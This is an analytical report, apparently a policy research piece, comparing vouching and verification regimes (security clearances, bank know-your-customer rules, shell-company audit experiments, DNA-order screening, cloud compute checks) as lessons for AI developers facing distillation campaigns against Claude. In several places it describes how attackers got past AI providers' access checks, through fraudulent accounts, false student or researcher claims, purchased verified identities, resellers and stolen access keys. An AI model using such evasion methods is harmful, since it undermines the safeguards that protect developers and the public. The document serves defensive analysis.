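Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude across the three campaigns. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach without trying to copy anything. The campaigns became obvious only when Anthropic compared accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent similar requests in a coordinated way.

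Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for education, security research and startups, and it tightened verification for all three. The accounts were not in a trusted-access programme, but such routes usually offer easier terms to people who can show that they belong to a favoured group. For an attacker, falsely claiming to be a student or security researcher may be the simplest way to get access.

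OpenAI has had a similar problem. In February, it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was using third-party services to hide where its accounts came from, according to TechInformed. The campaigns against Anthropic also grew. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic named seven companies in September and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba, about nine times the February total for all three companies. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%.

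Anthropic's strongest models have been less affected so far. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of them, a distillation case, involved a model in the Fable or Mythos class. This is encouraging, but Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and few people had access to these models for much of that period.

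### What identity checks would have stopped

Checking identity documents would have seriously hindered the network of 20,000 accounts, as long as Anthropic also limited each person to one account. The operator would have needed thousands of forged documents or thousands of real people willing to lend their names.

DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* surveyed websites that claim to sell accounts that have already passed know-your-customer checks, though some of these sellers may be cheating their buyers. Okta, a login-security company, found resellers offering AI access at discounts of 70% to 90%, and says fraudulent registration helps supply this market. *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, November 2026) described a seller offering access to Claude at 6% of the usual price. Prices that low suggest that the accounts cost very little to obtain, but nobody seems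 to have measured how often a bought or rented identity gets past the stricter checks for restricted models.

Even if attackers can buy verified identities, the price matters. If each one costs $100, a network of 20,000 accounts would cost $2 million, and the operator would have to pay again for every account the developer closed. That could put a cheap reseller out of business. But an attacker who wants one account to break into one company would pay only $100. Identity checks are therefore much better at preventing large-scale copying than at keeping out a single determined attacker.

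In the XZ Utils case, checking the people who complained might have been more useful than checking Tan. If Collin had known they were invented, he would have given their complaints much less weight and might have begun to doubt Tan, whom the complaints were helping.

Identity checks don't stop criminals from using stolen credentials. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a company's AI access keys from its software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company could have passed every identity check. Requiring its staff to log in with a physical security key would not have helped either, because software can use an access key without anyone logging in. Replacing access keys frequently, one of the controls in Anthropic's security attestation, would have helped more. With daily replacement, the stolen key would have stopped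 working within a day.

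## Security clearances: references and inherited approvals

An identity check can't show whether someone will misuse their access. The US government tries to find that out before it grants a security clearance. It can search police records, question people who know the applicant and prosecute anyone who lies, so it has much better tools than an AI developer. But governments with such tools have still let spies in, sometimes because one organisation took another's word for them.

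### How a clearance works

A clearance involves up to six steps:

1. A sponsor asks for it. Nobody can apply on their own. A government agency, or a company with a classified contract, has to confirm that the person's job requires access to secrets. The sponsor's word counts as evidence of need, not of good character.
2. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. The answers are only the applicant's word, but a deliberate lie can be a federal crime.
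3. Investigators search records and interview the applicant. The federal standards, in CustomsMobile's copy, include court records of divorces and bankruptcies. They also allow a lie-detector test in agencies with an approved programme.
4. Investigators question people who know the applicant. They start with the references on the form, but ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Sources* (2019) warns applicants that they may also contact people who aren't on it, and that the first references can help them find others. This step rests entirely on other people's word.
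5. An adjudicator reads the file and decides. The adjudicator relies on the investigators to have done their work properly.
6. An applicant who is refused can contest the decision. For contractors' employees, the procedure comes from the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992). They get written reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

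Adjudicators apply the 13 guidelines in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 4*. These cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. None of them covers how good the person is at the job. Most concern whether someone might be careless, or open to bribery or blackmail. The adjudicator weighs all the information, good and bad, to decide whether the person is "an acceptable security risk", in the words of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021).

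Investigators ask references for more than a recommendation. Government guidance tells them to find out how long and how well each source has known the applicant. *What Investigators Actually Ask Your SF-86 References* describes a form with questions about the applicant's honesty, finances, drinking, drug use and trouble with the law. References can also answer that they don't know the applicant well enough to respond. PGP's web of trust had no way to record doubts like these.

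### What references are worth

The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, has measured how much investigators learn from each kind of source. In *SSBI Source Yield*, Carney (1996) analysed 1,028 investigations for top-level clearances at four agencies. Every case involved some problem in the applicant's background, so the study shows how often each source revealed a real problem.

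| Source | Cases in which investigators used it | Gave information about a problem | Gave information the applicant had not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former spouses | 163 | 62% | 12.3% |
| Financial records | 987 | 29% | 7.2% |
| Interviews at workplaces | 1,005 | 24% | 5.6% |
| References the investigators found | 963 | 18% | 4.2% |
| Relatives | 204 | 53% | 3.9% |
| Local agency records, such as police files | 1,001 | 30% | 3.3% |
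| References the applicant listed | 928 | 15% | 3.2% |
| Neighbours | 983 | 10% | 2.3% |
| Education records | 666 | 1% | 0% |

Listed references gave no information about the problem in about 85% of cases. Some may have been protecting a friend, and others probably didn't know. Their silence is weak evidence that an applicant has no problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have a problem like the ones in the study, and the references reveal 15 of them without raising any false alarms. Of the 985 applicants who get a clean report, 85 still have a problem, so the rate falls only from 10% to 8.6%.

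References that investigators found themselves did only slightly better. This is surprising, because the usual complaint about references is that applicants choose them. Former spouses did best, since they know a great deal about the applicant and may have little reason to hide it.

Carney didn't count how often each source was the only one to reveal a problem. But a source can't have been the only one if the applicant had already disclosed the problem, so the figure for listed references is at most 3.2%.

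A later study measured this more directly. Kramer, Crawford and Richmond (2005), in *Implementation of a Two-Phase SSBI-PR at DSS*, evaluated a scheme for renewing clearances in which investigators contacted references and neighbours only if other sources had turned something up. To find out what this missed, they reopened 391 cases in which the other sources had turned up nothing, and did the remaining interviews and residence checks. These added relevant information in four cases, or about 1%, all of it fairly minor. The scheme cut the resources needed for renewals by about 22%.

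Investigators got most of their information from the applicants, who had disclosed the problem on the questionnaire or in the interview in 81% of Carney's cases. But applicants tended to play the problem down. Among a smaller set of cases that ended in refusal or resignation, the applicant made the problem sound as serious as other sources did in only 6.7%. Carney advised listening to the applicant but using other sources to investigate.

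References may still be more useful than these studies found, because applicants may be more honest if they expect investigators to talk to their friends. Neither study could measure that effect, and neither tested how well references expose spies. In Carney's sample, the most common problem was money, and allegiance was the first problem recorded in only two of the 1,028 cases. Spies would presumably take more care over their references than applicants with unpaid debts.

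### Accepting another agency's decision

Because investigations are slow and expensive, agencies are supposed to accept each other's clearances, a practice called reciprocity. They have often been unwilling to, which the Federation of American Scientists (2018) called one of the most vexing features of the system.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications* (2018), also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 7, tried to make agencies accept each other's clearances. An agency must normally accept one granted at or above the level it requires, and must decide within five business days. It may not ask for a new questionnaire, start new checks, or review the old investigation.

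The accepting agency can therefore see that a clearance exists, but not how good the evidence for it was. It can't see whether a reference hesitated, whether the adjudicator found the case difficult, or whether the investigator skipped steps. A shared database is supposed to show unresolved issues and any formal exception attached to the decision, but officials can authorise an agency to withhold entries for national security reasons.

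An agency can refuse to accept another agency's clearance if the investigation is more than seven years old, if the clearance was only temporary, or if new information has raised doubts. It can also ask what has changed since the last questionnaire and investigate the changes, but this relies on the applicant to mention them.

The main arguments for reciprocity, both made in ClearanceJobs' *NatSec@Work*, are that it saves government resources and lets people who already have a clearance start work sooner. I think another argument is that a second investigator would mostly ask the same people the same questions, so an applicant who fooled the first with a prepared story would probably fool the second too.

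That argument is much weaker if the first investigator was careless. A second look would then be useful, and reading an old file takes far less work than repeating the investigation, but the directive drops both checks. Some agencies have kept checking anyway. *Security Clearance Reciprocity*, a paper from the industry group INSA, criticizes some of them for judging the same investigation twice against the same standard, and the directive for leaving them too much room for interpretation.

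### Klaus Fuchs: an assurance without the doubts

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who fled to Britain in 1933 and worked on its secret atomic project from 1941. Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, recruited him. *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) explains that Fuchs got his clearance despite concerns at MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and that Peierls vouched for his trustworthiness. But by Peierls's own account, reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, he had thought of Fuchs for the job as someone he "knew and respected as a physicist", which is evidence only of competence.

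In late 1943, Britain sent Fuchs to the United States to work on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to an FBI file, the Americans let him in because the British mission had assured General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, that British security had cleared every member of the mission. Groves's organisation never asked for an investigation of any of them, and the FBI had agreed to stay out of the project unless military intelligence requested its help.

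MI5 kept its doubts about Fuchs to itself. In 1944, one of its officers advised against mentioning his "proclivities" to the Americans. The officer thought Fuchs was safer in America because he would find it hard to contact communists there, but Fuchs was passing bomb secrets to a Soviet courier in New York.

The Americans repeated the mistake in 1947. When Fuchs was due to visit again, a British official wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from Groves, and the commission cleared him 16 days later. The FBI found no sign that anyone had asked it to check his name. The commission's general manager later explained that it accepted British clearances just as the British accepted American ones. Intercepted Soviet messages exposed Fuchs's spying, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison in March 1950, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government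 history blog.

Two links failed here. Britain cleared a man it had doubts about, and then passed on the clearance without mentioning those doubts. Groves could have asked for Britain's reasons as well as its decision. A few days after Fuchs's conviction, the FBI proposed something like this, in which the foreign service would supply a written report and the scientist would fill in a questionnaire for the FBI.

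An American investigation might also have led to Fuchs's sister in Massachusetts, whose husband had been a member of the Communist Party. But the file lists this as known to the FBI by 1949, so investigators might not have found it in 1944. Groves might have wanted Fuchs anyway. Kassimeris and Price note that Britain cleared many scientists with communist sympathies during the war because winning the war came first.

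### Kim Philby and A. Q. Khan

Kim Philby had been working for Soviet intelligence for about six years when he joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, in 1940. MI5 searched its files and found nothing against him. Valentine Vivian, a senior MI6 officer, vouched for him because he knew the family. When Vivian asked Philby's father about his son's communism at Cambridge, the father dismissed it as a youthful phase.

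The chain failed at Vivian, who had little first-hand knowledge of Philby's politics. His endorsement amounted to the opinion of Philby's father, backed by a senior officer's authority. MI6 could instead have looked into Philby's marriage to an Austrian communist in Vienna in 1934, which came after the period his father was making excuses for.

In Abdul Qadeer Khan's case, an approval for one job was treated as approval for another. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO in 1972. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German venture that enriched uranium for nuclear power. The Dutch authorities had cleared Khan only for less sensitive work, but he was soon visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo. In 1974 he spent about two weeks there translating secret German designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. At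 the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan, where he used what he had learned to help build its nuclear weapons programme.

The failure was in the handover from the subcontractor to the plant. Staff at Almelo could have checked whether Khan's clearance covered the documents before letting him see them. They seem to have assumed that an employee of a familiar firm had already passed any necessary check. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it approved a consultancy for malware analysis and the consultancy's staff then used the model for a client's penetration test.

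### USIS: when the checker stops checking

In all three of those cases, someone relied on a wrong judgement. In the USIS case, the government relied on checks that allegedly never took place.

US Investigations Services (USIS) was a private company that did background investigations for the Office of Personnel Management, which supplied more than 95% of the federal government's investigations. Its contract required it to review every report for quality before submitting it. The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014) alleges that between March 2008 and September 2012, USIS released at least 665,000 investigations, about 40% of its total for the period, without completing this review.

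OPM paid from $95 to $2,500 for each investigation, most of it on delivery, so USIS made money faster by skipping reviews. According to the complaint, its staff used software that could mark large numbers of reports as "Review Complete" without anyone opening them. They called this dumping or flushing, and one email from April 2010 read, "Flushed everything like a dead goldfish." OPM also paid USIS $11.7 million in performance bonuses for 2008 to 2010.

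OPM nearly caught USIS in 2011, when it analysed one week of data and noticed that a few employees had released an implausible number of cases and that many reports marked as reviewed had never been opened. USIS blamed software faults. The complaint also alleges that the company stopped dumping while auditors were on site, and told staff not to log deficient cases under the name of the employee who did most of the dumping.

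Government Executive's *Top Contractor for Background Checks Charged With Fraud* (2014) quoted the defence that all 665,000 cases still went through OPM's quality review and then a review by the agency that had requested the investigation. But OPM had also hired USIS to carry out many of its final reviews, including reviews of USIS's own investigations. USIS did OPM's review for at least 103,000 of the more demanding cases in which it had allegedly skipped the first check.

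OPM later examined a sample of 1,100 of those cases. It found that 90.7% met its standards, 6.1% were incomplete but good enough for a decision, and 3.2% had missing information or an unresolved problem. If the sample was representative, about 9,600 of the 103,000 cases did not meet the standards, including about 3,300 with missing information or an unresolved problem. An agency that later accepted 50 of these clearances from other agencies would have had a better than 99% chance of accepting at least one based on a substandard investigation.

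The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Results of the OIG's Special Review of OPM's Quality Assessment* (2015) concluded that even this was too generous. It reviewed 120 of the 1,100 cases and disagreed with OPM's decision to accept 21 of them. Thirteen were missing information without explanation, five lacked a police check or an employment record, and for three OPM couldn't produce earlier files that had contained known problems. OPM conceded the five and disputed the three. It agreed that the 13 fell short of its standards but stood by classing them as usable. The inspector general had picked some of the 120 cases deliberately, so 21 out of 120 is not an estimate of the overall error rate.

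Nobody has shown how many people got a clearance they shouldn't have had. Many of the skipped reviews would have found nothing wrong, and USIS tended to skip the simplest reports first. But agencies were still dealing with the consequences more than five years after the alleged dumping ended, when the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration published its *Review of Questionable Background Investigations* (2018).

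Blake Percival, a USIS executive, had exposed the practice by filing a whistleblower lawsuit, which the government then joined. In 2015, USIS and its parent company settled by giving up their claim to at least $30 million in payments from OPM. The Justice Department noted that the lawsuit's accusations were still allegations and that no court had found the company liable.

### What an AI developer could copy

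An AI developer can't do most of what makes a clearance investigation work. It has no access to police intelligence or FBI files, and it can't compel a former employer to talk. Clearance investigators get most of their information from applicants, who have good reason to be honest because lying on Standard Form 86 can lead to prison. A false answer on a developer's form will usually lead at worst to a closed account or a lawsuit, so a developer should expect its questionnaires to reveal less.

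The checks a developer can copy most easily are among the least useful. It can phone a referee or confirm a degree, but in Carney's study listed references rarely revealed anything new and education records never did. Financial records were more useful, and a developer could ask applicants to agree to a credit check. But this would be intrusive for someone who only wants to test their employer's software, and debt is a poor predictor of whether a person will attack a hospital.

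A developer does have one big advantage in that it can review its logs of a hosted model when a new suspicion arises. When MI5 finally put Fuchs under surveillance in 1947, it found nothing because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts, and it could not go back and watch what he had done in 1944.

But the logs don't show what users do with the answers, and an attacker's requests can look like a defender's. A developer that monitors its users can therefore accept weaker initial checks, but only for misuse that is visible in the requests or that it can stop before much harm is done.

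Developers can also watch the people who do the vouching. OPM discovered from a single week of data that USIS was passing reports nobody had opened, and a developer could similarly look for administrators who approve dozens of users within a minute. It would then need to do more than ask the administrator for an explanation. OPM asked USIS for one and got a false answer, and according to the complaint, the dumping went on for more than a year afterwards. A developer could phone a few of the new users and ask what they do at the company, since a dishonest administrator would find their answers harder to explain away.

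## Know-your-customer rules: leaving the check to an intermediary

Banks face a version of the USIS problem because the law requires them to check their customers but lets them leave much of the checking to someone else. OpenAI took the idea of know-your-customer checks from banking, and Anthropic's identity checks resemble them. Unlike security clearances, know-your-customer checks have been tested in an experiment, in which researchers posed as suspicious customers and counted how many firms turned them away.

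### What a bank has to find out

The international rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose standards more than 180 countries have agreed to follow. A bank must establish who a new customer is, check the answer against independent documents, and find out what the account is for. It must then keep checking whether the payments fit what the customer said.

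If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls it. Suppose a London company wants an account. Its only shareholder is a company in the British Virgin Islands, and a lawyer holds that company's shares on behalf of someone else. Even if the London director's passport is genuine, the bank still needs to find the person who gives the lawyer instructions.

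FATF (2012) deals with delegation in two recommendations. One of them, Recommendation 17, lets a bank accept identification work already done by another firm, such as a law firm that introduces a client. The bank must get the basic facts about the customer immediately, make sure it can get copies of the documents on request, and satisfy itself that someone supervises the other firm. It can't delegate the ongoing monitoring of payments, and it remains ultimately responsible for the check. This is better than reciprocity between US agencies, where the agency that accepts a clearance may not review the old investigation.

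Recommendation 13 covers correspondent banking, in which one bank holds an account for another. A small Estonian bank can't settle dollar payments itself, so it opens an account with a large bank that can. Its customers' dollars then flow through the large bank, which never meets those customers. The large bank has to study the small one's business, reputation and controls, and a senior manager has to approve the relationship. The small bank is responsible for knowing its customers, so the large bank doesn't normally have to check them one by one. The large bank is still responsible for its choice of partner and for monitoring what comes through the account.

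### Asking 3,773 firms for a shell company

A shell company has no real business, but it can own a house or hold a bank account, and it may cost only a few hundred dollars. Most shell companies are legal and harmless, but one that nobody can trace to its owner is very useful to a criminal. The firms that set up companies are therefore supposed to collect proof of who their customers are.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether company-formation firms check their customers' identities. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each email asked the firm to set up a company, and most asked which identity documents it required. The researchers stopped before buying anything.

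They assigned the emails at random, so that any differences in the answers would come from differences in the emails. Low-risk consultants came from countries such as Norway and New Zealand. Others came from countries with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. A third group were citizens of countries that people associate with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Some otherwise low-risk consultants offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

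In 48% of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID. In 22% of replies, it asked for no identity documents at all. The table gives the results for the international sample, which excludes most US firms. The last four columns are percentages of the firms that replied, calculated from the study's counts.

| Type of email | Sent | No reply | Wanted certified ID | Wanted weaker ID | Wanted no ID | Refused |
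|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 45% | 34% | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 54% | 33% | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58% | 37% | 26% | 13% | 24% |
| Extra payment | 381 | 50% | 28% | 35% | 12% | 25% |

The signs of corruption hardly changed what firms asked for. Findley and colleagues say those signs made firms less likely to demand certified documents, but the drop is mostly because fewer firms replied. Among firms that did reply, the share demanding certified documents fell only from 34% to 33%. The study's broader conclusion still holds, because FATF expects firms to examine risky customers more closely, and these firms treated an Uzbek procurement consultant about the same as a Norwegian.

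Firms were somewhat more careful about terrorism, mainly in that fewer of them answered. When offered extra money, fewer firms demanded certified ID, but the number that asked for no ID at all did not rise, so the bribe seems to have bought laxer paperwork more than complete anonymity.

The researchers sent a harmless follow-up to firms that had never answered, asking whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so caution does not explain most of the silence.

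A criminal needs only one firm that doesn't ask for ID. In the international sample, 8.4% of emails led to an offer with no ID required, so a customer would have to write to 12 firms on average to get one. If the firms' answers were independent, someone who wrote to 30 would have about a 93% chance of at least one such offer. The average rose to about 18 firms for the terrorism profile, so a terrorist would have to send only a few more emails. This is the same problem as the lenient voucher, except that attackers don't have to know in advance which firms are lenient.

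Allred, Findley and colleagues found in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in tax havens complied best with identity rules, despite the havens' bad reputations. A customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get an untraceable company, compared with about 8 in rich countries. Outside pressure had led many havens to license and inspect these firms, and several countries that regulate them had nearly perfect records. In the separate US sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied wanted no identity documents. Intermediaries can therefore check customers well, but someone has to supervise them.

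New rules on paper did not have the same effect. Findley, Gullo and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of reform (*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, 2022). The share of emails that led to an offer without ID rose slightly, from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a demand for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two lists of firms differed, so this is weak evidence that compliance declined, but the results show no clear improvement.

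One of the main reforms in that decade was the public register of company owners. Owners had to declare themselves but didn't have to provide proof. Britain's register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Britain began to require identity checks in November 2025, and lets approved intermediaries carry them out.

### Mossack Fonseca's missing owners

Mossack Fonseca, a law firm in Panama, set up companies mostly for banks, law firms and other intermediaries acting on behalf of their own clients. It treated these intermediaries, of which there were more than 14,000, as its customers and left it to them to know who owned each company.

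This could have worked if the firm had been able to get the names whenever it needed them, as Recommendation 17 requires. Its leaked records, known as the Panama Papers, show that it often couldn't. In 2015 an internal audit found that it knew the real owners of only 204 of the 14,086 companies it had set up in the Seychelles. In 2016, after it learned of the leak, it tried to fill the gaps, but two months later it still could not identify the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands.

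Some of the intermediaries probably did know their clients, so the missing names don't prove that nobody had checked. But Mossack Fonseca could use an intermediary's records only if the intermediary still had them and was willing to share them, and some of those relationships were years old by the time it asked. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if it let a reseller keep the only list of users and asked for it after an attack.

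### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, acquired an Estonian bank in 2007 and turned it into a branch the next year. The branch had a profitable business with customers who lived outside Estonia, many of them in Russia. Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm that Danske hired, counted about 10,000 such customers between 2007 and 2015 in its *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018). About €200 billion passed through their accounts. The firm examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those who looked riskiest, and found the vast majority suspicious. Suspicious customers aren't necessarily criminals, and the firm couldn't say how much of the money was illicit.

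The chain was longer than it appeared, because some of the branch's customers were unregulated intermediaries that moved money for clients the branch didn't know. In an October 2013 memo, staff described a scheme that used Russian government bonds to help ten of these intermediaries send their clients' money abroad. They admitted that the branch did not fully know who the clients were. In an earlier draft, they had added that the scheme could therefore be used for money laundering, but a manager had that line removed.

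The branch needed other banks to handle its dollar payments. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2020) describes the role of one of them, Deutsche Bank. Deutsche Bank rated the branch's risk at 8 out of 10 in 2007, 9 in November 2009 and 10 in September 2010, but kept the account until October 2015. Over those eight years it cleared more than $267 billion for the branch in about 1.6 million transactions.

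Deutsche Bank therefore saw the danger and measured it. It also visited the branch, trained its staff and warned that it might close the account. But it had no rule for when a high score should end the relationship. In November 2013 a compliance director wrote in a draft memo that there was a "basis for closure", but there is no sign that the director sent it to anyone before the account closed. Two weeks later, the same director argued for keeping the account and reducing the risk.

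Deutsche Bank relied on the branch's assurances. In 2008 the branch said it was moving away from non-resident customers, but the number of them rose from about 3,500 at the end of 2007 to about 3,900 at the end of 2012.

Deutsche Bank's monitoring flagged 340 suspicious transactions between 2007 and 2015, or about one in 4,800. Even if most of the payments were innocent, that is a very small share for an account where investigators later found thousands of suspicious customers. A correspondent bank sees an amount, a sender and a recipient. If both parties are shell companies, the payment may look like ordinary trade.

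Deutsche Bank's dealings with FBME, a bank based in Cyprus, show what a correspondent bank can miss. In 2007 Deutsche Bank asked who owned one of FBME's corporate customers. FBME replied that it had checked the owner but that Cypriot law prevented it from giving the name. Deutsche Bank kept working with FBME for another seven years. The US government later determined that the owner was a Russian businessman with links to a Syrian research centre that developed non-conventional weapons.

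Another correspondent did leave the Estonian branch in 2013 over concerns about money laundering. According to Bruun & Hjejle, a different bank then seems to have expanded its work for Danske to include the branch. The branch's customers kept their access to dollars even though one bank had acted on its suspicions.

### Assurances that went round in a circle

Several regulators that might have broken the chain relied on the bank they were supposed to supervise. In June 2007 Russia's central bank warned Denmark's regulator, the Danish FSA, about the branch's customers. The Danish FSA asked Danske, whose head of legal affairs and chief auditor both reported no problems, and passed that answer to its Estonian counterpart. Estonia's regulator had inspected the bank that year and found real weaknesses, but Danske told the Danish FSA that the inspection had produced no "material observations".

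In 2012 Denmark's regulator asked again, and Danske's head office based its reassuring reply on information from the branch. Later that year, the regulator gave the US Federal Reserve a statement of support for Danske, which wanted to open a branch in New York. When new questions came up in April 2013, a Danske email described the regulator as "very worried" because it had already confirmed to the Americans that the bank met its requirements. A voucher that has already given its assurance has a reason to hope it was true, which makes it harder to investigate impartially.

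That same month, the branch met Estonia's regulator and wrote the minutes itself, recording that the regulator accepted the bank's internal rules as satisfactory. The regulator added that the branch's appetite for risk looked above average. Danske then sent the minutes to Denmark's regulator as further reassurance. Two national regulators, a head office and internal auditors all seemed to support the branch, but much of their information came from the branch. Anyone who treated their support as independent would have counted the same evidence several times.

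A whistleblower inside the branch reported the problem in December 2013. By February 2014 at the latest, Danske knew that its controls in Estonia were inadequate, but it lied to American banks about them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. Danske pleaded guilty in 2022 and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. New York's regulator took action against Deutsche Bank for its own failure to monitor the account. The law held both banks responsible, but only after the money had gone through.

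### Who pays the checker

In 2013 non-resident customers made up only about 2% to 4% of the branch's customers but produced 99% of its profits before credit losses. The people who decided whether to keep those customers were deciding whether the branch would make money. The branch also paid 25 agents commission for finding customers. Investigators later judged 42 employees and agents suspicious, though they couldn't establish how many had colluded with customers.

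USIS earned money for each investigation it delivered, and the branch earned money from each payment. For both, a thorough check took time and might lose them business, while the harm from a bad check fell mostly on someone else. The same problem occurs in lending, where loan officers who earn more for approving more loans tend to approve worse ones. They screen more carefully when bad loans reduce their pay.

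But greed doesn't explain everything. For *Banking bad?* (2024), a follow-up to the shell-company study, Findley, Nielson and Sharman approached banks around the world on behalf of real shell companies they had set up. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that they approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries. The researchers varied each company's claimed annual revenue from $500,000 to $30 million. If banks were trading risk against profit, they should have been more receptive to the richer companies. They weren't, and they treated the risky companies almost the same as the safe ones. Findley and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that banks simply follow their routines.

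These results are compatible with the Danske case because the two involve different decisions. The experiment tested how banks answer a stranger's email, when the money is hypothetical and a clerk can follow a script. Danske and Deutsche Bank had to decide whether to give up an established customer. Deutsche Bank kept serving the branch partly because it was an important part of the bank's worldwide relationship with Danske. Paying the checker by volume may therefore do less damage when someone applies than later, when the checker has to act on a warning.

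The experiment also found that about a third of the replies that asked for identification did not specify that it had to belong to the beneficial owner, so any representative's passport would have been accepted. These banks could therefore collect genuine documents about the wrong person. An AI developer might make the same mistake by verifying the administrator who submits a company's form without learning who controls the company.

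### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA is a closer comparison for AI than money laundering in one respect. A single bad payment rarely causes a catastrophe, but a few DNA sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus. Many companies that make DNA to order therefore compare each order with a list of worrying sequences and check whether the buyer is a genuine researcher with a good reason to want the DNA.

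Rules on customer checks are patchy. In the United States, possessing the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, which caused the deadliest flu pandemic on record, requires federal approval, but buying a fragment of its genetic material does not. Under a 2024 federal framework, researchers with government funding had to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders and customers. The framework relied on suppliers' own statements that they screened, and it didn't bind buyers who used private money.

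In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to make screening verifiable. The deadline passed without a replacement. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already tested suppliers' screening. With the FBI's knowledge, they sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the material. The suppliers broke no law, and the fragments were harmless by themselves.

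The test was a better measure of how suppliers check orders than of how they check buyers. The buyers were real biosecurity researchers with no plan to hurt anyone, so a supplier might have shipped even after investigating them thoroughly. But a supplier usually questions a buyer most closely after something in the order worries it, and may never do so if the order looks innocent. An AI developer that demands more proof of identity only when its software flags a request would have the same weakness, because anyone who got past the software would also avoid the extra identity check.

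DNA suppliers also often rely on a laboratory's word. If a university employs the buyer, the supplier may reasonably infer that the buyer is a scientist. It learns much less about whether the university knows what that scientist is working on. AI developers depend on employers in the same way, but they can at least close a hosted account, whereas a supplier can't recall DNA it has already shipped.

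### Checking who rents the computers

Governments have considered similar checks for cloud computing, where companies rent out the powerful chips that train and run AI models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. The rule would also have required the companies to ensure that their foreign resellers ran identity checks, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

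The department had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025. President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the rule's AI provisions that January, though the older order behind the identity checks remained. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let export controls cover remote use of restricted chips. The bill would give cloud companies a strong reason to find out who their customers were, but it still needed the Senate's approval.

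More ambitious proposals would make these checks part of an international system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists them among eleven measures for halting dangerous training runs, along with a register of chips and ways to verify where chips are after they are sold. The proposal is modelled partly on rules against money laundering.

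A cloud company could see who holds an account, how they pay, and how many chips they use for how long. That is much more useful for finding someone who is training a very large model than for finding someone who is misusing a finished one. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ calculations as a possible initial threshold for a training run. If someone ran a stolen model that needs two trillion calculations for each token (a word or part of a word), producing 100 million tokens would take 2 × 10²⁰ calculations, or 1/50,000 of that threshold.

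The cloud company may not know the end user, either. If it rents chips to a software firm with 10,000 customers, its records contain only the firm's name. The 2024 proposal treated resellers much as Recommendation 17 treats third parties. It let someone else perform the check but held the cloud company responsible for it. The Mossack Fonseca case is a good reason to ask who would hold the end users' names and how quickly the cloud company could get them.

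### What AI companies lack

An AI developer that sells through a reseller or a cloud platform is in roughly Deutsche Bank's position. The developer controls something valuable, and the intermediary deals with the customers. The reseller earns money on every request, so it has a reason to keep a doubtful customer.

A developer can do better than a correspondent bank if it can read the requests. A bank learns very little from an instruction to pay $160,000 to a company, but a developer can learn a great deal from a long series of requests to break into a hospital's network. The developer loses this advantage if the intermediary keeps the logs, and has less of it if the intermediary mixes many people's requests in one account, as the resellers behind the fraudulent Claude accounts did.

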